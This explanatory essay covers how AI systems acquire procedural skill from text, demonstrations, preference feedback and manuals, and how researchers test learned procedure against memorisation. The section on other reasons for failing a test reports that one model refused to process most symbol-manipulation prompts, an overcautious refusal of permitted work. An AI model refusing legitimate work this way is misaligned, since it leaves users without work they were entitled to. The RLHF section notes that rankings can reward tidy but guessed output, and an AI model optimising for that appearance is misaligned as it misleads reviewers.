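# How AI systems acquire procedural skill from human demonstrations, documentation and feedback

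## What is procedural skill, and what can an AI system learn it from?

Procedural skill is the ability to carry out a kind of task reliably, including on new cases and under changed conditions. People show it when they cook, drive or keep accounts. Engineers now try to give it to language models, which produce text; to agents, which are language models given software that lets them click, type and run programs; and to robots. These systems learn most of this behaviour in training rather than having it programmed by hand. They learn it largely from human-written text and manuals, recordings of people at work, and human judgements about which of two results is better.

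Each of these systems contains a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights so that the network's outputs fit some signal. This produces a policy, the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does next. Sources of skill therefore differ in the signal they provide and in whether they change the weights.

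### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) that a person can know all the facts about a task and still be unable to do it. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them and recites them correctly, but may still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others won't help, since he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end.

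Ryle thought instructions were useful but belonged in manuals for novices, as "banisters for toddlers". He also distinguished drill from training. A circus seal can learn a complicated trick by drill and repeat it blindly, whereas a recruit trained to read maps can assess his own work and recognise and correct his errors. Much of the argument about AI systems is about whether they are more like the seal or the recruit.

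Some philosophers, known as intellectualists, reject Ryle's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes their view, held by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson among others, that to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that a learner could know this fact and still be unable to swim, for example after an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully says, "that is a way in which you could swim too". Intellectualists commonly answer that the learner must grasp the fact in a practical way. One of them, Pavese, models this on a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the system can already execute. Critics find the idea of a practical grasp obscure or question-begging. The dispute matters less for judging a machine than it might seem, because on Pavese's account anyone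 with the practical grasp also has the ability, so both camps would test the machine by having it perform the task.

The people who supply the material may also be unable to describe everything they know. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep his balance with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how he does it. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks but cannot use them until they have practised at the bedside. Polanyi argued that even when people teach a skill, they rely on the pupil's own intelligent effort to carry out the instructions and discover what the teacher has left undefined. If Polanyi is right, an expert's account of a job has gaps that the expert will find hard to identify.

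### Expert systems and ALVINN

Builders of expert systems, which are programs that reason with if-then rules obtained from a specialist, ran into this problem in the 1970s. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes one called PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Engineers worked through 100 chosen cases with a physiologist and extracted 55 rules, which no medical textbook recorded. On 150 further cases, the program and the expert agreed roughly 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly one defined a match. Patient questioning about concrete cases could therefore draw out a good deal of an expert's knowledge, at least in a narrow field, but it was generally slow. Feigenbaum wrote that much of what experts know stays private because they are unable to state it, and he called acquiring such knowledge "the bottleneck problem"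 in building these programs.

The alternative was to have the machine copy an expert doing the job. ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University, steered a converted Chevrolet van from camera images. The first version, which Pomerleau presented in *ALVINN* in 1988, learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, though he hoped to train the network on a person's driving. Within a few years he had done so. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that adjusted its weights while a person drove, with the current camera image as input and the person's steering direction as the correct answer. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive parts of the road it had never encountered, at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

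A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the driver's demonstrations didn't show the network how to return there after drifting off. To supply those examples, Pomerleau shifted each camera image sideways in software, making 14 extra views in which the van seemed to be off-centre, and used geometry to compute the corrected steering direction for each one.

### What counts as skill

Reconciling a company's expenses is an office task with the same features. Once a month, a clerk downloads the card statement, matches each charge to a receipt and to an entry in the accounts, asks colleagues about whatever does not match, and files a report. Most lines on the statement take seconds. A few take longer, such as a hotel bill in euros that differs from the charge by some cents, a refund that arrives a month after the purchase, or two identical taxi fares that might be a double charge or a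 round trip.

Reconciling March's expenses perfectly is little evidence of an AI system's skill if March was in its training data. To count as skilled, the system has to handle April, with employees and merchants that were not in that data. It has to keep working when the software vendor moves a button or the finance department lowers the amount above which staff must produce a receipt. It also has to succeed repeatedly. A system with a 90% chance of getting any one month right has only about a 28% chance of getting through twelve months without a failure, if the months are independent (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28). And it has to do this without a person to correct its results or answer questions that a competent clerk would settle alone.

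It is open to argument whether a written manual counts as help under this standard. Clerks consult manuals too, so it seems fair to allow one, provided the claim of skill is about the system together with its manual. It is also open to argument where recovery from mistakes belongs. It fits best under changed conditions, because a system that has posted a charge to the wrong account has changed the ledger into one that nobody prepared it for. The ability to handle such situations also distinguishes Ryle's recruit from the seal.

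### How human material enters a system

A language model's first source of procedural skill is text. In pretraining, the model receives a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable, by reducing the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. This is the only training signal, and nothing in it marks one passage as sound procedure and another as a bad idea from a forum. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, followed by a jumble of web text that included material on plant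 breeders' rights. A base model has probably been trained on bookkeeping textbooks, complaints about late refunds and the expense policies of many firms, but it has not been trained on this firm's ledger.

A demonstration is a record of someone doing the task. For a language model, it may be a well-written answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token signal as pretraining and also changes the weights, but it trains only on example responses. For robots and software agents, learning from demonstrations is usually called behaviour cloning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) represents the data as pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ), where aᵢ is the action the expert took in situation sᵢ. Training raises the probability π(aᵢ | sᵢ) that the policy π gives to that action. This signal is much denser than a verdict on the finished job because every step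 comes with a right answer. However, a demonstration of turning right at a crossroads doesn't show how close the decision was.

A screen recording of the clerk at work would show many things the clerk would never think to mention, such as sorting the statement by amount before starting to match. It needs to include the clicks and keystrokes, because from video alone a system has to infer what the person did. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis reserve the word "demonstrations" for data that include the actions. Even a complete recording leaves out the reasons. If the clerk skips a taxi fare, the recording doesn't show whether the clerk was waiting for a colleague's reply or overlooked the line. Inverse reinforcement learning, one branch of the field, therefore tries to infer the goal behind the expert's actions, while behaviour cloning reproduces the actions. Rare exceptions are missing too, unless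 the recorded month happened to contain one. And a competent clerk seldom posts a charge to the wrong account, so the recording, like ALVINN's driving data, has few examples of recovering from mistakes, and small errors can grow once the system works alone.

Preference judgements work on finished outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same request, and engineers train a reward model to predict which one people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. With x for the request and y for the response, the training maximises

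E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the reward model's score, D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model π has moved from its starting point π₀, and β sets the price of moving. The weights of both models change. As Lambert explains, the score belongs to the whole response, where fine-tuning works token by token. It indicates what a better response looks like and which kinds to avoid, without dictating a particular one.

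Suppose the clerk's manager ranks pairs of finished expense reports and prefers the one that groups open questions by employee and explains each one. The manager might never have been able to write that standard down. Ranking avoids Polanyi's problem in this respect, since people can often recognise good work that they cannot describe. But the ranking does not show how the clerk produced the reports. If the manager does not open the receipts, a tidy report based on guesses can rank above a clumsy one that is correct. The ranking also does not include the manager's reasons, and it covers exceptions only if they appear in the reports being compared. Mistakes that the clerk made and then repaired are usually not visible in the final version. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", which seems right for this case.

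The remaining route does not change the weights. A model can read a document while it works, and the document becomes part of its input. There is no training signal, and the text affects what the model does only while it stays in the input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls what training has put into the weights passive knowledge and what an agent obtains at runtime active knowledge. Active knowledge includes skill files, which are folders of written instructions that an agent can open as it works. The survey also describes a "procedural gap", in which an agent has access to a tool but may be unable to work out when to use it, how to combine it with other tools, or how to check its output, much as Ryle's chess player had maxims but could not apply them.

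The company's expense manual would give the order of the steps, the amount above which a receipt is required, and the name of whoever approves exceptions. A good manual also gives reasons, which the recording and the ranking both lack. It is also easier to update. When the finance department lowers the receipt threshold, someone edits one line of the manual, whereas a model that has learned the old threshold may need further training. The manual leaves out most of the judgement, such as how many cents of difference could still be due to the exchange rate, or when two taxi fares look like one journey charged twice. It covers only the exceptions that its author remembered and thought worth writing down, and many manuals offer little help with recovering from mistakes beyond a telephone number.

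A model can also learn from its own attempts, without a demonstrator. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model trains on attempts scored by an automatic test, such as a unit test for a program or a known answer to a sum. For the expense report, such a test could confirm that the totals agree with the ledger, but it could hardly confirm that the clerk was right to query the second taxi fare.

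## How can a test tell a learned procedure from a memorised one?

A correct expense report for March looks the same whether the AI system learned how to match charges to receipts or memorised the answers. To tell which it did, a tester has to change the task so that a memorised answer no longer gives the right result but the procedure still does.

### Test designs

The simplest change is to use a fresh case, such as April. Fresh cases guard against contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. Language models train on text scraped from the web, where popular tests appear with their answers, and outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data to check. A fresh case prevents a system from passing by recalling one particular answer, but it is less useful for exposing a system that has stored many similar months and adapts the nearest one, because April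 may look a lot like March.

Changing the rules is a harder test for a system that has memorised a procedure. Suppose a firm announces that a refund now belongs to the month of the original purchase instead of the month when the money arrived. A competent clerk can adjust after one sentence of instruction, but a system that has learned only the usual routine will probably keep following the old rule. Robot benchmarks such as LIBERO-PRO make comparable changes to objects and their positions.

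A tester can also add an irrelevant detail, such as a line on the receipt about the hotel's pool, to see whether the system can pick out the facts the procedure needs. Or the tester can lengthen the task. A system that has learned the procedure for adding two-digit numbers can add ten-digit ones, but memorised sums would cover few of them. Even with a sound procedure, though, errors accumulate over longer tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability q and nobody corrects errors, n steps in a row succeed with probability qⁿ. At q = 0.99, that is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. A gradual decline like this is compatible with real skill, but a collapse when the task grows by a single step is more suggestive of memorisation.

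Paired runs measure what a teaching aid contributes. An agent does the same task once with the aid and once without it, and the tester compares the scores. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, did this for 500 skill files, using about 1,000 tasks and 19 combinations of agent and model. (SkillsBench is a smaller test of skill files, in which curated ones raised pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*.)

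Shaposhnikov's group also scored the method separately from the result. In one task, the agent had to repair a script written for an outdated command-line tool. One hidden checklist covered the result, such as whether the new script downloaded the right files to the right folder. The other covered the method, such as whether the script logged in the way the skill file prescribed. A skill file that raises only the method score has changed how the agent works without enabling it to do anything new. The method scores should be discounted somewhat because the tasks and checklists came from the skill files, which almost guaranteed an advantage to an agent that had read the file, and because a language model did the marking.

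Checking more than the result matters most when a system can get the result by luck. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tests whether models can tell if any assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. A model that answers yes too often can score deceptively well, so the paper also requires the assignment itself, which a program can check. Similarly, a test using the expense report would require the receipt behind every match, since the totals can be correct even if the system guessed.

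### Addition in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) altered the rules of 11 tasks that language models handled fairly well. One was two-digit addition. The procedure in base 9 is the same as in ordinary base 10, except that a column carries one to the left when it reaches nine instead of ten. So 45 + 37 is 82 in base 10 and 83 in base 9, because 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over.

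GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got 100% of the sums right in base 10 but only 23.4% in base 9. When Wu and colleagues asked it to think step by step, it got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check whether GPT-4 understood base 9, they gave it the much simpler task of naming the number that comes after a given one, and it was right 90% of the time. This suggests that it usually understood the rule for base 9 but usually failed to apply it when adding.

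A base's familiarity seems to have mattered more than its similarity to base 10. GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 38.4% in base 11. Its accuracy dropped similarly on other tasks when the rules changed. With step-by-step prompting, it correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs. Python numbers the items in a list from 0, and when the prompt said that numbering started at 1, GPT-4 was right only 24.8% of the time. It judged whether a chess opening was legal with 87.8% accuracy, but after the researchers swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

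These results don't show that GPT-4 had only memorised answers. It did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that did better on the ordinary version of a task mostly did better on the altered one too. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%. Sixteen examples seem too few to teach addition from scratch, so it more likely already had a partly general procedure but usually defaulted to base 10. Wu and colleagues likewise concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

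### Word problems with new details

GSM8K is a popular set of grade-school word problems. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates and produced 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They also made longer versions, for example by adding another price band and a discount to a question about the price of a phone call. In another set, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

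The researchers tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of them: Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft; GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024; and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
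| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues thought the results supported the view that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They also suspected contamination, because 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on a typical set of new versions.

The evidence from new names and numbers turned out to be weak. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-ran that part on 20 of the open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. If a question is hard for a model, most versions of it probably will be too, so fifty versions are not fifty independent pieces of evidence. With this taken into account, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended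 to contain larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the effect in about half of those 8. For 5 of the 8, the effect disappeared in all four alternative prompt formats. But the paper did not retest the irrelevant clauses, which had caused much larger drops, so its criticism does not undermine that finding for the models of 2024.

### How much of the weakness remains?

Distractions in school mathematics questions now affect strong models much less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 questions. Distracting text caused performance to collapse in only one model, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models were also largely unaffected by changes of format and wording.

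A harder version of the test uses problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) transformed the text of such problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some open-weight models fell to zero on some transformations. Gemini solved 99% of the problems when the text followed a winding path horizontally, but 65% when the same text ran vertically. Gemini's difficulty was in reading the question, because the mathematics was identical in both versions.

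Ordinary typing errors also lower accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 97% of a sample of GSM8K questions correctly, but its score fell to 93% with keyboard typos and to 82% with swapped letters. Across the paper's four tasks, its "thinking" mode, which reasons at length before answering, lost more accuracy to keyboard typos than any other leading system.

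There is less evidence on altered rules, and it is less encouraging. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two small models trained by reinforcement learning had to reason from rules that contradicted known facts. The larger model, with 7 billion weights, saw its score fall from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the smaller model's score fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models arithmetic problems in base 7 and base 10, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. The models solved every base-10 addition at least once. On average, 40% of the base-7 multiplications remained unsolved after all 32 attempts, a higher share than for base-10 multiplications.

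*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were among the strongest that spring, on open-ended questions about what would follow if something were different. All six fell well short of a perfect score. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than Wu's result, because tracing the effects of an imagined change through several interacting causes is difficult in itself.

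The strongest models no longer seem to have most of the fragility that researchers found in 2023 and 2024, at least on school mathematics. It persists in smaller models, on text with an unusual layout, and probably to some extent wherever a rule contradicts what the training data usually contain. However, Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, so newer models may have trained on them, and a good score on those questions is now weaker evidence than it would have been in 2024. GPT-5.4's small drop in score on the transformed competition problems is better evidence because those transformations are more recent.

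The other complication is that reported failures go out of date within months. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles of a Sudoku variant called Snowflake. In October, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time, usually in under a minute. Between the two tests, the researchers changed the program that generates the puzzles, so the results are not strictly comparable, but that change alone is unlikely to explain the rise from none to nearly all.

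### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average score does not show how reliable a system is on repeated attempts. Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability p, independently each time, and tries k times. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and the chance that all of them succeed, as with the twelve months of expense reports earlier, is

pass^k = pᵏ.

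With p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass@k is almost exactly 1 and pass^k is about 0.43.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which an agent serves simulated customers, for example by changing an order under a shop's written policy. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks overall. On the retail tasks, its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%.

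The right measure depends on what happens to the failures. A programmer with a reliable automatic check can let the system make many attempts and keep one that passes, so pass@k is informative. The finance department has no such check for expense reports and will file whatever the system produces, so it should use pass^k.

Both formulas apply to a single task, so replacing p with an average over many tasks can give the wrong answer. For example, two agents can both average 90% success but have different pass^8 scores. One has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.43. The other always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^8 is 0.9. The second agent is much easier to work with because users can learn which tasks not to give it.

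Repeated attempts help to show whether a low first score comes from an unreliable procedure or from having no working procedure at all. In arithmetic tests by Liu and colleagues, one model got 14% of six-digit multiplications in base 7 right at the first attempt. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved more than 99% of them within 32 attempts. It solved 84%, so some problems must have been much harder for it than others. A smaller model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 at the first attempt and 98% within 32, which suggests that it could carry out a procedure but seldom did. The same model never solved a multiplication of seven or more digits in that base.

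Researchers therefore run each task n times, count the c successes, and estimate pass@k and pass^k for each task before averaging across tasks. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual estimate of pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate is the share of those choices that contain at least one success. The matching estimate for pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share that contain only successes.

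### Passing tests and producing usable work

All these measures depend on what counts as a success. In software, success usually means passing automatic tests, which are quick and objective but cover only what their author thought of. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, has examined how much these tests miss.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of cases. When METR's reviewers read the code that had passed, they judged none of it ready to merge into the project, because it had too few tests of its own, gaps in documentation, formatting errors or poor structure. The code still had value, since the reviewers estimated that repairs would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced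 developer would need for the whole task.

METR followed this with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark made from real problems in open-source software, and a pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes as though deciding whether to accept them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, some for code quality and others because the change broke something else or did not solve the problem.

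Maintainers are not perfectly consistent judges. METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. The figure of one half is already adjusted for this. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the work, so METR did not claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so the proportion may well be lower now. But the gap is likely to matter in other work too, such as an expense report with correct totals that nobody in the finance department can follow.

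### Other reasons for failing a test

An AI system can also fail a test despite having the skill. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% of its accuracy on the transformed competition problems, far more than GPT-5.4, but mainly because it refused to process most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The score correctly records that it did not solve the problems, but gives little information about the model's mathematical ability.

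A model's settings can have a similar effect. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests models on rules with exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions, much like an expense policy. GPT-5.4 got one difficult case wrong at its default setting, where it answered immediately, but got it right at "low" reasoning effort, which made it deliberate first. Two other configurations of leading models also failed that case, so it was hard, but GPT-5.4's failure at the default setting didn't mean it lacked the ability.

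Tools can make a model less robust as well as more capable. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of solving the GSM-Symbolic questions and found that writing and running a program was less robust to the changes than reasoning in text. It suggests that a model that misreads the question writes the mistake into its program, which the computer executes as written, whereas a model reasoning in words may still recover. Limits on output may also affect results. Liu and colleagues allowed each answer 10,240 tokens, which may have cut off some long multiplications.

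Scoring and difficulty also need checking. An automatic marker may reject a correct answer because of its format. An altered task may also be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to memory, as with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one could argue base 9 is harder than base 10 because its sums have more digits on average.

People would probably do worse on altered tasks as well. Most adults would add more slowly in base 9 and sometimes carry at ten out of habit. Wu and colleagues accept that people might score lower under a time limit, but hypothesise that they could apply the procedure correctly given time to think and revise. That is plausible, but they did not test people on their tasks. Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly wrote that the scores of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only the names changed,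 but they did not test any schoolchildren. Without human scores on the same questions, a drop of five or ten points is hard to interpret. GPT-4's fall from 100% to 23.4% on two-digit sums is much too large for a few extra digits to explain.

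## What does a model learn about doing things from written text?

Pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, so it favors learning a procedure only where the procedure improves those predictions. Procedures often do so in worked solutions, program code and repair guides. To predict the next line of a worked solution, for example, a model must either have memorized that solution or compute the next step.

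### Why prediction can favour computing over storing

The slope of a line through two points is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). For the points (93, 28) and (74, 47), that is (47 − 28)/(74 − 93) = 19/(−19) = −1. If all four coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to 99, there are 100 million ways to choose them, so most slope questions in the training text will be new to the model.

Suppose a page gives two points on a line and the next token is the line's slope. A model that has only stored earlier answers has to guess. If it gives the correct token a probability of 5%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. A model that computes the slope might give the correct token a probability of 95%, for a loss of about 0.05. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so over many such pages it favours weights that compute the slope, if small adjustments can reach them.

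Worked solutions make the computation easier to learn because they include the intermediate results. After "47 − 28 =", the next token depends on only two numbers. There are just 10,000 subtractions with whole numbers below 100, and many also appear in texts about prices or football scores. A model could memorise many of these and still have a general procedure for calculating slopes, much as people use memorised times tables in long multiplication.

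However, a model can lower its training loss without learning a general procedure. It can memorise a textbook example that appears on thousands of web pages, or learn a rule of thumb that is usually right. GPT-4's trouble with base 9 fits this account, since carrying at ten gives the right answer for nearly all the addition that people write down.

### Tracing answers back to documents

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) investigates which training documents a model's answers depend on. The researchers studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. Both models calculated slopes. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7,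 and the larger one solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose only types of problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time.

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it from the training data, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model instead, with a score of the form

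∇ℓ(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(document).

Here ℓ is the model's loss on a piece of text, and the gradient ∇ℓ lists how that loss would change with each weight. If the gradients for the document and the answer point in similar directions, an adjustment that makes the document more probable also makes the answer more probable, and the score is positive. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. Its inverse corrects for how much more easily training can shift some combinations of weights than others. The full matrix is far too large to compute, and even an approximation for the larger model involved more than 300 billion numbers.

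Scoring the entire training set for a single question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining the model. Ruis and colleagues therefore scored a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

The answer appeared in the 500 highest-ranked documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find documents in the sample that gave the result of a step, but these ranked below the top 500.

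The documents that ranked highly for mathematical questions often showed a method. For slopes, they included a multiple-choice question about the formula and a JavaScript function that returns the equation of the line through two points. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. One worksheet on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

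The researchers also checked whether the documents that scored highly for one question did so for others. In the smaller model, the scores for two different slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for two factual questions, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. This is roughly what we would expect if the model had learned a procedure for slopes. A document that shows how to subtract the coordinates and divide the results shifts the weights in a way that helps with any pair of points, whereas a document that gives the height of Everest is of little use for an unrelated factual question.

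Slope questions also have similar wording, which could by itself make their scores correlate. To test this, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked similar but required no calculation, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" The scores for this question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for real slope questions. The highest correlations came from answers that shared both the procedure and the formatting, so formatting did have some effect.

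The evidence for a shared procedure is strongest for slopes. In the larger model, 138 of the 190 pairs of slope questions were more highly correlated than any slope question was with a question of another kind. The count was 84 of 190 for arithmetic in the smaller model and only 34 of 190 for equations, where the researchers attributed most of the correlation to superficial similarities.

Code was heavily over-represented among the most influential documents for mathematical questions. It was also over-represented among those that made the models' answers less probable, so the study doesn't show that adding more code to the training data always helps.

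The models' written steps were sometimes wrong. For the points (93, 28) and (74, 47), the smaller model reached the correct ratio, 1/−1, then wrote that it would multiply this by −1, which would have given +1. It still gave the correct answer, −1. The steps a model writes may differ from how it computes the answer.

### What influence scores cannot prove

Ruis and colleagues describe their results as "evidence, and not proof". The 2.5 billion tokens were a small part of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. The researchers think this unlikely for such simple mathematics, especially as the documents they found were so relevant. The scores also cover only the network's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. The researchers treat the attention layers, which bring in information from other positions, as fixed. They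 also leave out the models' fine-tuning, on the view that it mostly brings out abilities the model already has (the superficial alignment hypothesis).

It is also unclear what an influence score measures. The mathematics assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is not true of neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies the method to grammar, therefore interprets a score as the model's response to giving a training sentence more weight, "rather than a direct prediction of retraining without it".

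Ruis and colleagues tested the method by retraining, though only on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated this without 2,000 of them. Accuracy was 57% when they removed examples at random and 38% when they removed the ones the method scored as most influential. The scores therefore contain information about which examples matter.

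In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on pretraining. They trained small models in pairs, one on all the data and one without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They then took the questions that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. These sentences made up as much as 86% of the top ten for one grammatical pattern, but at most 35% for facts. Most of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the question, for example by mentioning Paris without saying that it is the capital of France.

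A page of slope code might similarly rank highly because of its notation, even if the model learned the method elsewhere. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the earlier study did not isolate the property of interest. However, their models were far smaller than Cohere's, and influence functions may behave differently at larger scale.

For the same slope questions, the document scores of Cohere's two models had an average correlation of 0.03, although both had trained on the same data. The reason is unclear. Ruis and colleagues suggest that larger models rely on text that is more abstractly related to the question. Noise may also contribute, since the top document for one of the larger model's slope questions was about a lunar eclipse. The study makes it likely that the models did not retrieve stored answers to slope questions, but it is much weaker evidence about which documents taught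 them the method.

### Pretraining on simple algorithms

Researchers can test cause and effect more directly if they generate the training data themselves. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences with no meaning. In one task the model predicted properly nested brackets, such as ({}). In others it copied a sequence, removed repeated symbols (122 becomes 12), tracked a stack of items, or predicted the next state of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes by fixed rules. Most of the models had two layers and represented each token with 16 numbers. The researchers then trained each model on a practical task and compared it with a model trained from random weights.

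One of these tasks tested recall. The model received 30 pairs of markers and values, then had to give the value that belonged to one marker. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up by an overlapping team, reports that models starting from random weights reached 11% accuracy on this task, while models first trained on brackets reached 98%. The bracket training probably helped because predicting a closing bracket requires finding its partner earlier in the sequence, which is also a kind of recall. When the team shuffled the symbols within the training sequences, the benefit disappeared.

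Much of the useful structure was in the attention layers. After training on the copying task, a model that kept all its weights scored 18.8% on recall. When Shinnick and colleagues kept only the attention layers and reset the rest to random values, the score rose to 99.0%. The MLP layers had apparently learned something specific to copying that interfered with the new task.

The researchers could even combine parts of different models. The table gives average percentage accuracy over ten runs. "Reversed addition" means addition with the digits in reverse order, so the model can carry as it writes.

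| Starting weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| All layers from removing repeats | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Attention layers from removing repeats | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| All layers from the automaton | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
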